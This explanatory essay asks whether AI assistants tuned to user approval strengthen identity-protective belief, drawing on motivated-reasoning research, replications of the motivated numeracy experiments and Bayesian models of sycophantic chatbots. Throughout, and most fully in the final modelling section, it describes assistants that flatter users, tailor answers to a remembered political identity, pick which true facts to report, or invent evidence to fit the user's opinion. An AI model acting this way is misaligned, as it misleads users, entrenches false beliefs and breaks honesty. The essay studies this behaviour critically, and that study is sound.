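# Do AI assistants tuned to user approval strengthen identity-protective belief?

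## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer all kinds of questions, including factual ones that divide their users' societies. Developers tune these assistants partly on what people like, and some assistants now keep a record of who the user is. Psychologists have long studied how people judge a factual claim by whether it suits their group or their hopes. The worry is that an assistant tuned to please may give people reasons for what they already wanted to believe.

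One such question is whether laws that let citizens carry concealed handguns raise or lower the homicide rate. Only evidence can answer it, yet the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, observes that Democrats and Republicans fight over it harder than they fight over prayer in public schools. People who value equality and community tend to think that concealed carry increases crime, while those who value hierarchy and individualism tend to think that gun control increases it by leaving law-abiding citizens less able to protect themselves, according to Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*.

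Suppose Nora and Carl both put the question to the same assistant. Nora mentioned months ago that she canvasses for the Democrats. Carl once asked for help with a speech to his local Republican club. Nora's answer opens with studies linking such laws to more violent crime and dismisses the contrary findings in half a sentence. Carl's answer spends three paragraphs on those contrary findings and calls the rest disputed. Every sentence in both answers may be true. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a panel of AI judges check political answers for four kinds of slant, none of which requires a false statement: leaving out one side's facts, hedging one side's claims more heavily, treating one position as the only defensible one, and moralising beyond the evidence. Nora and Carl may each end up more confident, in opposite directions,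 than if they had seen all the evidence. Neither can easily notice the slant, because neither sees the other's answer.

Their question is about a *contested fact*, meaning that it has a factual answer but social or political groups disagree about what the answer is. Experts may still agree. For example, Americans are split on whether human activity is warming the climate, though climate scientists largely agree that it is.

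### Why people believe what suits them

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Both affect which memories, rules and strategies people bring to a problem. People who expected to have to justify their judgments to others, for example, relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. People with a directional goal favour the memories, rules and strategies that seem most likely to give the conclusion they want. Kunda called reasoning with either goal motivated, but Kahan and other later writers use *motivated reasoning* only when a wish for a particular conclusion affects how someone seeks or weighs evidence.

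On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures and work out a theory of why people with their personality tend to succeed. The belief then feels justified, because they don't notice that they also have memories supporting the opposite conclusion, which they would have recalled if they had wanted to reach it. Kunda admitted that most of the evidence for this biased search was indirect and called the case for it "by no means ironclad". The claim that people need a justification they find plausible has held up better and matters more here.

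The bias may begin with the way a person phrases the question. Someone who wants a thing to be true asks whether it is true, and people testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. In one experiment that Kunda describes, subjects read an account of a person's behaviour and days later judged that person's fitness for a job. Subjects considering a job suited to an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour and rated the person as better suited to it. Subjects considering an introvert's job did the reverse. None of them had any evident stake in the answer. A person who types "do concealed-carry laws deter criminals?" has already chosen which kind of evidence to look for, and an assistant that simply follows the wording will supply it.

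An assistant can also supply the justification for a belief. *The marketplace of rationalizations*, by the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022), builds on Kunda's constraint and argues that the justification need not come from the believer. People can't simply decide to believe that the moon is made of cheese, however much money they are offered; they need reasons that bear on whether it is true. But others can produce those reasons in return for money or status, and Williams sees much of political media as a trade of this sort. An assistant could provide such reasons at a low price and tailor them to one person. There is some evidence that its arguments can be flawed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models that reason step by step give in to the user less often in their final answers. Under pressure from a user's view, however, these models often defend the biased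 conclusion with an argument that reads well but contains contradictions or miscalculations, or presents only one side of the evidence.

### Wishes, groups and the use of a false belief

Williams separates social reasons for wanting a belief from personal ones, which would hold even if nobody else ever learned of the belief. For example, expecting a good future is pleasant, and dwelling on one's faults is painful. An addict may deny having a problem because admitting it would mean having to act. Such beliefs are *wish-driven*, meaning that people hold them more firmly than the evidence warrants because they would like them to be true.

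*Identity-protective cognition* is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, adds that people are more likely to accept misinformation and resist its correction when it affirms their identity. A simpler, competing explanation of public disputes over science is that people lack the knowledge or skill to follow the evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues ran an experiment to test the two explanations against each other in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*.

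Kahan argued in 2013 that a person can be better off with a false belief. If Carl is wrong about handguns and homicide, his error practically never affects him or his family, because his vote and opinions have too little influence to change the law or the homicide rate. Disagreeing with his friends may harm him considerably, because a person's view on this subject has become a sign of whose side they are on, and the wrong view can make them look disloyal or stupid. The same is true of Nora. Both benefit, as individuals, from believing what their friends believe, whatever the evidence shows.

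Williams argues that it is easier for Carl to belong at the club by sincerely believing what he is expected to say than by keeping an accurate opinion to himself and pretending to agree. Pretence is tiring and risky, since he would have to keep two sets of opinions apart and might be found out, and an accurate private opinion on gun laws would be of little use to him. In this account, nobody makes the choice consciously, and the belief feels like a response to the facts to the person who holds it.

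This account does not quite fit a conversation with an assistant, because the conversation is usually private and the assistant cannot drop Carl from the club. If Carl is still protecting his identity there, it must be because the habit of protecting his standing persists when nobody is watching, or because he is collecting arguments to use later on people who can affect his standing.

### How an assistant picks up what a person wants to hear

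The first source is training. Commonly, people see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three datasets that differ in who chooses: in one, members of the public vote on answers at an open website; in another, paid workers choose as if they had written the request themselves; and a third draws annotators from five countries to capture a range of values. Sometimes another model judges the answers using a written rubric, and a rubric that asks for supportiveness or social harmony can reward deference. *Approval tuning* means any training or adjustment of an assistant on signals of what users or raters like, including continued use.

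This can happen even if the developer doesn't want flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated agreeable answers as better and were keener to use the assistant again. Training can pass on even a slight preference for agreement, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this preference weak and uneven in the rating data they examined. The concern is that training will produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Because an assistant should agree with a user who is right, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only *inappropriate agreement*, in which the assistant endorses, or fails to challenge, a claim that needs correction or qualification.

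Training of this kind makes a model generally ready to please, but it cannot by itself produce different answers for Nora and Carl when they ask an identical question. For that, the model needs to know something about them. One way is through a *user profile*, stored information that the model receives along with the question. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统*, reported that ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 by saving facts when users asked it to, and that a year later a background process started searching past chats for useful details. Since an upgrade in June 2026, the system also revises its memories over time. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported that paying users in the United States would get the upgrade first and free users within weeks. Most uses of such a memory are harmless or helpful,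 such as when a remembered allergy improves a recipe. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants, isolates the harmful case, in which a question calls for a neutral, factual answer but a stored political stance or identity influences the response.

Even an assistant with no memory can respond to cues in the conversation itself. Fu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A user may state an opinion, which the model can simply echo, or give only an identity, in which case the model has to guess what such a person thinks and lean towards that guess. A model prone to one is not necessarily prone to the other. The guess can also be wrong. If Carl is a Republican who privately suspects that concealed carry raises crime, an answer tailored to his party would push him back towards his group's position and away from his own. Such an answer might not please him, and it might strengthen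 identity-protective belief more than an echo would.

### What a claim of amplification has to show

To say that assistants amplify identity-protective or wish-driven belief is to make four claims at once:

1. The assistant shades its answer to the person.
2. The person's belief moves.
3. Identity or a wish, and not only the information in the answer, drives the movement.
4. The change outlasts the chat.

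Shading is the easiest to test, since a researcher can hold the question fixed, change only the information the model is given about the user, and compare the answers. A slanted answer doesn't necessarily change the user's mind, since Carl may skim it and think what he thought before. Researchers often track *attitude extremity*, which is how far a person's stated position lies from the middle of the scale. A person who starts at the end of the scale cannot move further out. People may still become more certain even when their position doesn't change.

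The motive is the hardest part to establish, and Kahan's 2016 essay uses Bayes' theorem to show why. Under the theorem, a reasoner multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the new evidence fits the claim than its rival. The initial odds express the person's *prior belief*, what they thought likely before seeing the evidence, for whatever reason. In motivated reasoning, people's wishes affect the likelihood ratio because they give evidence more or less weight depending on the conclusion it supports. Kahan then imagines six people who read a study on human-caused climate change. All agree that the evidence deserves a ratio of 3, but two of the Republicans already knew the study and had taken it into account, so for them it adds nothing.

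| Person | Party | Belief before | Weight now | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 67% | 3 | 86% |
| Dave | Democrat | 91% | 3 | 97% |
| Daphne | Democrat | 33% | 3 | 60% |
| Rita | Republican | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| Ron | Republican | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Rose | Republican | 67% | 1 | 67% |

The gap between the party averages grows from 38 percentage points to about 55, even though nobody has interpreted the evidence to suit a group. An experiment that gave six such people a perfectly even-handed assistant would still record polarization. A slanted assistant makes it even harder to tell whether identity or a wish caused the movement. If Nora trusts the assistant and it shows her only one side, she will move towards that side even if all she wants is the truth. That would be a harm, but it would come from the selection of evidence, and urging Nora to be more open-minded would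 not fix it. To show that identity or a wish caused the movement, a researcher has to vary the person's stake in the conclusion while keeping the evidence the same.

A questionnaire given right after the conversation cannot distinguish a lasting change in belief from a passing mood or an argument still fresh in memory. Telling them apart requires a later measurement. For an assistant that people consult every week, the effect of many conversations may also differ from the effect of one.

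### Compared with what

Whether an assistant amplifies a belief can depend on what it is compared with. In an invented example, Carl puts the chance that concealed-carry laws reduce homicide at 70%, and would still say 70% after an evening alone. A balanced answer from an assistant would bring him to 60%, the shaded answer to 72%, and an hour with a friend from the club to 80%. The shaded answer therefore strengthens his belief by 2 percentage points compared with no conversation and by 12 compared with a balanced answer, but weakens it by 8 compared with the hour with his friend.

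Each comparison answers a different practical question. Comparing an assistant with a neutral one shows what a developer could change by design. Comparing it with the friend or a search engine shows what happens when people turn to an assistant in place of what they used before, and the alternative a study picks matters a good deal. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites work in which chatbots endorsed users' views more often than human peers did, based partly on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters there often point out the questioner's fault, while chatbots tend to console. But those commenters are strangers whom the questioner has invited to pass judgment. Carl's friends at the club know him and haven't been asked to judge him, so an assistant could easily flatter users more than the forum does but less than the club does.

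Many experiments use a *baseline assistant* as the neutral comparison for an agreeable one. A baseline assistant is a model used as supplied, with no added instruction to agree or disagree. Approval tuning may already have made this model lean towards the user, in which case the comparison will understate the effect of agreeableness. An assistant that flatly contradicts Carl is not a safe neutral standard either. It may provoke *defensiveness*, in which a person rejects or avoids information because it feels like an attack on them or their group, and leave him more attached to his view than if it had said nothing.

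## Experiments on how identity affects the reading of evidence

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested whether identity changes how people read evidence by giving 1,111 American adults the same numbers and changing only what the numbers were about. Each participant read about one invented study, which tested either a new cream for skin rashes or a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Hardly anyone has a political stake in a skin cream, so if Democrats and Republicans read the cream results alike and the gun results differently, politics must be part of the reason.

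### A table that misleads at first glance

The cream study compared patients who used the cream for two weeks with patients who did not. Participants saw four counts and had to work out the totals and percentages themselves. All of these figures appear below.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

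The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* explains that the right way to read the table is to compare the share of each group that got better. That was 223 out of 298 with the cream and 107 out of 128 without it, so people who used the cream did worse. Most people instead use one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, where 223 users got better and 75 got worse, so the cream seems to work. But rashes often clear up on their own, and the top row doesn't show how many would have done so without the cream. Others look only at the first column, where 223 people got better with the cream and 107 without it, and overlook that far more people used the cream.

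Kahan and colleagues chose the counts so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, so the same four counts meant that the cream helped.

In the gun version, the rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose over the next year. With 223 under "decrease in crime", the ban seems at a glance to have worked, which would suit Nora. But the percentages show that cities with a ban did worse, which would suit Carl. When the headings are swapped, the quick answer suits Carl and the right one suits Nora. Participants had to say which result the study supported, rather than what they thought of gun laws, so there was a right answer whatever happens in real cities.

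### The claim that skill widens the gap

Participants also took a nine-question test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. If public disputes over facts come from poor understanding, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans should agree the most. But numeracy might widen the disagreement if people are protecting their identities, since numerate people are better able to reach the answer they want.

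Across all versions, 59% of participants got the task wrong, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Among people with the top numeracy scores, 75% read the cream table correctly, with no real difference by political outlook, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Kahan and colleagues estimated the gap in accuracy between partisans whom the right answer suited and those it did not. The gap was 25 percentage points for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for people who had answered seven correctly.

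Their explanation is that people decide how hard to think partly by whether they like the first answer that comes to mind. Suppose that Carl opposes the ban and is good with numbers. If a glance at the table suggests that the ban raised crime, he stops there and gets it wrong. If a glance suggests that the ban cut crime, he looks again, works out the percentages and discovers that it did not. If Carl were less numerate, he might also want to look again, but he would not find the mistake. The estimates fit this explanation fairly well. High numeracy raised a conservative Republican's chance of a right answer by 21 percentage points when that answer was welcome and by 3 when it was not. For liberal Democrats, the figures were 32 and 11.

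On this account, bias affects whether numerate partisans do the calculation, but those who do it get it right. This fits awkwardly with Kahan's own definition of motivated reasoning, in which a wish changes how much weight a person gives to evidence. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* starts from that definition and examines how motivation could produce the effect at all.

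The statistical evidence for the extra division among numerate people was also thin, and the finding needs to be replicated before other work relies on it. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4 or as high as 36. In the working paper, Kahan and colleagues reported that the key term in their model was 2.17 standard errors from zero, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. They had also chosen the form of the model partly by looking at plots of the results.

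### Repeating the experiment

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) made an early attempt at replication in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that it was stronger among more numerate participants. Kahan objected in an email to them, reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. He wrote that their study differed from his in critical respects, including the number of participants and how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's site, also raises the question of whether this was a convincing replication, given that Ballarini and Sloman had been testing a way to reduce bias.

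Kahan had a point about sample size, because margins of error shrink only with the square root of the number of participants. With a quarter of the participants, his 20-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 32 points, and most studies of that size would miss the effect even if it were real. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) report in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* that Kahan and Ellen Peters, one of his co-authors, repeated the experiment on a new sample and got the same result.

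But larger studies have also failed to replicate the effect. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that the study found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. In 2020, Baker and others gave people similar problems on several political topics, and Chung and colleagues summarise the result as a bias that depended on partisanship, not numeracy.

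Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered Kahan's objections most directly, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel designed to represent the whole population. Before starting, they checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the original counts with labels about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

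People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also read it correctly more often, and their advantage was just as large when the right answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, having an answer that suited their politics improved accuracy more among less numerate people (19 points) than among more numerate people (2 points), although this difference could be due to chance.

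Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The count is crude because researchers disagree about what a success is. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, reported reproducing the effect with 746 people, fewer than planned, yet Stagnaro and colleagues list it among the failures. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that people judged two fictitious studies in line with their attitudes to climate change, but the evidence on whether numeracy changed this was inconclusive. These results make it hard to maintain that skill with numbers reliably makes partisans more biased. The simpler finding, that people read a table somewhat better when they like the answer, has been replicated more often.

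### Identity or prior belief

Even a 9-point effect does not establish that identity is responsible. Carl is a Republican, but after years of reading about the subject, he may also believe that gun bans raise crime. If he misreads a table that favours a ban, the cause could be his loyalty or his prior belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this problem in 2021. Stagnaro and colleagues explain that people who reason well may rely more on their prior beliefs about a topic without relying more on their identity. That would also produce the original numeracy result.

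A prior belief can reasonably change how carefully people check their arithmetic, though it should not change the arithmetic itself. A cook will weigh an apple again if the scale shows 5 kg, but not if it shows 150 g. Someone who expects gun bans to raise crime has the same reason to recheck a table that at first seems to show a ban reduced it. Numerate people who recheck are more likely to find a mistake in their first reading. Surprise alone can therefore produce the selective checking that Kahan attributed to identity protection, even in people who only want the right answer.

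When asked what the study supports, some participants may also report what they think is true after weighing the study against everything else they know. The table gives them little reason to change their minds, because with 426 cases, a difference between 75% and 84% is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

Kahan's original data contain a hint that prior beliefs matter. Whatever their politics or numeracy, people were about 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, a belief largely unrelated to party affected the answers about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

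The clearest example is from October 2020, when Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans the cream problem and one table about COVID-19 (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022). Democrats and Republicans did not differ reliably in accuracy on any of the four politically charged topics, which were lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The vaccine result is weak evidence against an identity effect because the parties had not yet settled their positions on vaccines, but they were already divided over masks and lockdowns.

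Maguire and colleagues included a fifth table as a neutral comparison. It showed how often COVID-19 and flu patients had a dry cough. Whichever way the numbers pointed, 86% of participants read them as showing that the cough was more common with COVID-19. That answer favored neither party. Participants had presumably heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19, and they read the table in line with that expectation.

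Yu and Opfer asked 1,000 Americans for their opinion before showing them the table. Political outlook correlated only weakly (0.24) with opinions on gun control and crime. Numeracy did not increase bias when Yu and Opfer measured it by political outlook, but it did when they measured it by the person's own prior opinion. More numerate people did better with results they agreed with and worse with results they disagreed with. The same was true for the skin cream, about which people had formed an opinion only minutes earlier. Identity is unlikely to explain that result, because people's standing among friends doesn't depend on their opinion of a fictitious cream.

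Yu and Opfer's result favours the prior-belief explanation, but not decisively. They had not planned this analysis, and they recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A person who has just given an opinion may also want to have been right, which is still a motive, though one unrelated to any group.

### Why statistical adjustment is not enough

An obvious remedy is to measure people's prior beliefs and adjust for them. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, people were still 8.1 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 9.3 points before the adjustment. They were a further 6 points more accurate when the answer agreed with their prior beliefs. This is some of the best evidence that identity has an effect apart from prior beliefs.

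Still, adjusting for prior beliefs can err in both directions. Survey questions measure beliefs only roughly. Two people may give the same answer about gun control even though one is far more certain, and that person may also be the stronger partisan. Party membership then partly reflects differences in prior belief that the survey missed, so the adjusted figure overstates the importance of identity.

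The opposite error arises if identity shaped the prior belief. Carl may hold his view on guns because of the people he spends time with. Kahan, in a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote, argues that wanting to hold the group's view can cause both a person's prior belief and their reading of new evidence. The prior then seems to drive the reading, although the two only share a cause. Adjusting for the prior would remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for. A researcher with only a table and a questionnaire can't tell how much of each error is present.

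A better experiment would change how much a person wants a claim to be true without changing how likely they think it is. Attaching a party label to the claim doesn't do this, because the label can change both. A Republican who learns that Republican leaders believe a claim has a new reason to want it to be true, but if he trusts those leaders, he also has a new reason to think it is true.

The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). Participants answered factual questions, many of them politically charged, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true figure was higher than theirs or that it was lower. They had to judge whether the message came from a source whose messages were always true or one whose messages were always false.

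Suppose Carl thinks a crime figure is equally likely to be above or below 100. From his point of view, a truthful source and a lying source each have a one-half chance of saying "higher". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives him no evidence about which source sent it, however strong or biased his prior belief. If he trusts "higher" more than "lower", the difference must come from something other than his prior belief about the figure. Participants did put more trust in messages that favoured their party.

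This is stronger evidence of a political motive than any version of the table can give. But it depends on people stating a true midpoint, which many find difficult. If Carl gives his most likely figure instead, he may honestly think the truth is more likely to be on one side of it, and his prior belief would again affect the result. The experiment also measures trust in a source rather than skill in reading data, though trust may matter more to someone who asks an assistant for a summary.

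### Paying people to be accurate

Partisans may also give survey answers that they don't believe in order to support their side, since they lose nothing by being wrong. A football supporter can similarly insist that the referee was wrong while privately suspecting otherwise. If an answer is insincere, a small payment for being right should change it.

Chung and colleagues cite two 2015 studies, by Bullock and others and by Prior and others, in which people recalled facts or interpreted text. Partisan differences shrank when researchers paid participants for accuracy or asked them to be accurate. Some answers that surveys record as partisan beliefs therefore probably show party loyalty rather than what people believe.

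Offering people money before they see the evidence can make them read it more carefully. Offering it afterwards is more a test of whether they will report what they took from the evidence. In a 2018 study described by Chung and colleagues, Khanna and Sood made the offer after showing people the table. Payment reduced bias among opponents of concealed carry but not among supporters. The sample included few conservatives and nobody with low numeracy, so the study provides only limited evidence.

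Chung and colleagues were the first to offer money for right answers. In May 2021 they showed 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases, and promised two-thirds of them $1 for answering correctly. About 42% of people were right with or without the offer. Guessing would have given 50%, so many people must have used a misleading shortcut, and offering them money doesn't teach them to compare percentages. The result suggests that most wrong answers were honest mistakes, but it cannot show that the partisan bias in people's answers was sincere.

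Without the offer of payment, the estimated bias was 4 points among the less numerate and 15 among the more numerate. With the offer, it was about −1 and 9. The fall was similar in both groups but too uncertain to rely on. The difference between the more and less numerate just missed statistical significance without payment and reached it with payment. This slightly supports Kahan, though nothing else in the study does. When Chung and colleagues separated liberals from conservatives in an unplanned analysis, payment greatly reduced bias among conservatives and increased it among the more numerate liberals. Khanna and Sood had found that payment reduced bias among liberals but not conservatives. Because the two studies found opposite patterns, it would be rash to conclude that either side is more sincere.

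The order of the questions also mattered. Bias appeared only when the numeracy test came after the table. People who took the test first read the table about as well whether or not the result suited their views, perhaps because they were already in the habit of calculating. The bias was therefore fairly easy to remove, and it may also depend on how difficult the evidence is. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's ideological bias dropped significantly when the same problem came in a simpler form.

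### Whether corrections backfire

If people put protecting their identity above everything else, correcting a falsehood might make them believe it more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a *backfire effect* in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Participants read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some read a version that also described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that the weapons had existed than conservatives who did not.

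The finding became famous, but later experiments mostly failed to reproduce it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing issues on which partisans would be expected to resist correction. They found no correction that backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

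The four researchers then worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), which tested corrections of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. Other partisans protect their views in different ways. Chung and colleagues cite work by Bisgaard in which people accepted an unwelcome fact but blamed their political opponents for it. Participants in Khanna and Sood's study questioned the credibility of the source. Carl might accept that crime fell in one city after it passed a gun law, but credit the local police instead of the law.

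Fear of backfire is a poor reason for an assistant to let a false claim pass, although an individual may still react badly to a clumsy correction, and a belief that becomes more accurate can slip back later. A correction is more likely to make the assistant less popular than to backfire. Carl may learn something from being corrected and still give the answer a low rating.

### What an agreeable assistant would do under each explanation

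Politics probably has a modest effect on how people read a table. The effect was about 9 points in the most representative sample and too small to detect on several questions about COVID-19. Whether identity or prior belief causes the effect matters more for assistants than its size, because the two explanations predict different things about Nora and Carl.

Under either explanation, an honest assistant could widen the gap between partisans if they use it selectively. Suppose that Carl cannot work out the percentages but his assistant can. He asks it only when a glance at a table doesn't give him the answer he hoped for or expected, and the assistant then corrects his mistake. Carl would be right mainly when the right answer suits him, like the most numerate partisans in Kahan's original experiment, even though the assistant never misled him. An agreeable assistant would also help him find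 fault with a table that he had read correctly.

If identity is the main cause, the damage should be greatest on subjects that mark people as belonging to one side, and fairly small on a subject like skin cream. A balanced answer would help less than its author might hope, because Carl would still have a reason to prefer the half that supports his side. Making the subject less of a test of loyalty should help more than adding another study.

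If prior belief is the main cause, an agreeable assistant should do harm on any subject on which the user already has an opinion, including the cream, even if the user doesn't want a particular answer to be true. Researchers can use Bayesian models of a user and a chatbot to calculate how far the user's confidence would rise. The remedy would also be simpler, because good evidence from a source that Carl trusts should gradually change his mind.

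The sharpest test would use people whose own opinion differs from their party's. Suppose again that Carl privately doubts his party's view of concealed carry, and give him two assistants, one that echoes his doubt and one that argues his party's case. He should be less critical of the first if his prior belief governs how he reads evidence, but more ready to accept the second if he is protecting his place in the group.

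## Formal models of a user and an agreeable assistant

The experiments on reading tables could not fully separate identity from prior belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model that leaves out identity and wishes and shows what an agreeable assistant would do to a user who only wants the right answer. Reports of people becoming deluded after long chats prompted their work. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the chat logs of 19 such people and found signs that the user and the chatbot influenced each other.

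### One round of conversation

The user in the model is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact, H. To fit the model to Carl, suppose purely for illustration that concealed-carry laws do not reduce homicide. That truth is H=1, and the false claim that they do reduce it is H=0. The user starts by giving each a 50% chance. Every round then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. A user who gives H=0 a 70% chance voices it 70% of the time.
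2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The bot picks one piece to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced, even if the bot has to invent it. The *sycophancy rate*, written π, is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. If the user voices the other opinion in the next round, a sycophantic reply supports that one instead, since the bot has no goal of convincing her of H=0 or H=1 in particular.

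The user assumes that all the bot's replies are impartial. Evidence for H=0 has probability 3/5 if H=0 is true and 2/5 if it is false, so each report of such evidence multiplies her odds on H=0 by 1.5. Each report of evidence for H=1 divides them by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This hardly ever happened with an impartial bot. It became more common as π rose, and happened in half of the conversations at π=1. The replies at π=1 contained no information about the truth, so the user became sure of whichever view she happened to voice early on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50 rounds and found a rate of 44.5% at π=0.8.

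Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It misled some users too, so made-up evidence alone does some of this damage. But it misled fewer users than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero, because its evidence did not keep confirming the user's latest opinion.

### A bot that reports only true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that could not invent things but could still choose which of its two true facts to report. Fewer users became deluded than when it could invent things, but the rate was still higher than with an impartial bot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

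A short calculation shows how true facts can mislead. It uses the paper's numbers but is not in the paper. Suppose a bot always picks whichever of its two facts pleases the user more. If she voices the falsehood, the bot can support her unless both facts favour the truth, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so she hears a fact for the falsehood in the other 64% of such rounds. If she voices the truth, she hears a fact for the falsehood only when both facts favour it, which happens 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5).

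A user who is 50% confident in the falsehood voices each view half the time, so 40% of the facts she hears favour the falsehood. An impartial bot would give her the same share, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But if she happens to hear three more facts for the falsehood than against it, her confidence in it rises to 77%. She then usually voices the falsehood, and more than half of the facts she hears support it. Above about 71%, she tends to become more sure of the falsehood, although every fact she hears is true. If the conversation could go on forever, a user who started at 50% would have about a 15% chance of reaching 99% certainty in the falsehood.

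### A user who always voices the group's view

The user in the model is frank. When she has doubts, she sometimes voices them, and the bot then gives her facts that support them. Carl, by contrast, might privately give H=0 a 50% chance but always tell the assistant that concealed-carry laws reduce homicide, because people at his club say so.

The effect on Carl is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% belief has log-odds of 0, and each new fact adds to or subtracts from that number. In this model, every fact changes Carl's log-odds by the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. The figures below are again new calculations from Chandra and colleagues' numbers, and they assume Carl trusts the bot.

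| Bot | Reports favouring the falsehood | Average change in log-odds for the falsehood, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | −0.08 |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | +0.11 |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | +0.41 |

The middle row is 0.64 × 0.41 minus 0.36 × 0.41. After ten average rounds with this bot, Carl's belief in the falsehood would be about 76%, compared with 31% after ten rounds with the impartial bot. He would reach 99% after about 40 rounds. In a 100-round conversation, his chance of reaching 99% would be more than nine in ten, while the frank user's would be less than one in six.

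When H=0 is false, the sycophantic bot reports facts favouring it 64% of the time. An impartial bot would do so only 60% of the time if H=0 were true, so Carl would see more support for his group's view than if it were right.

A real person might always voice the group's view out of habit or to collect arguments for the club. If the assistant has a user profile that lists his party, it may support the party's view even when he voices no opinion. In each case Carl weighs every fact fairly and still ends up believing what his group believes. His identity affects what he tells the assistant or how it answers him, but not how he reasons, so he could take Kahan's table test and show no bias.

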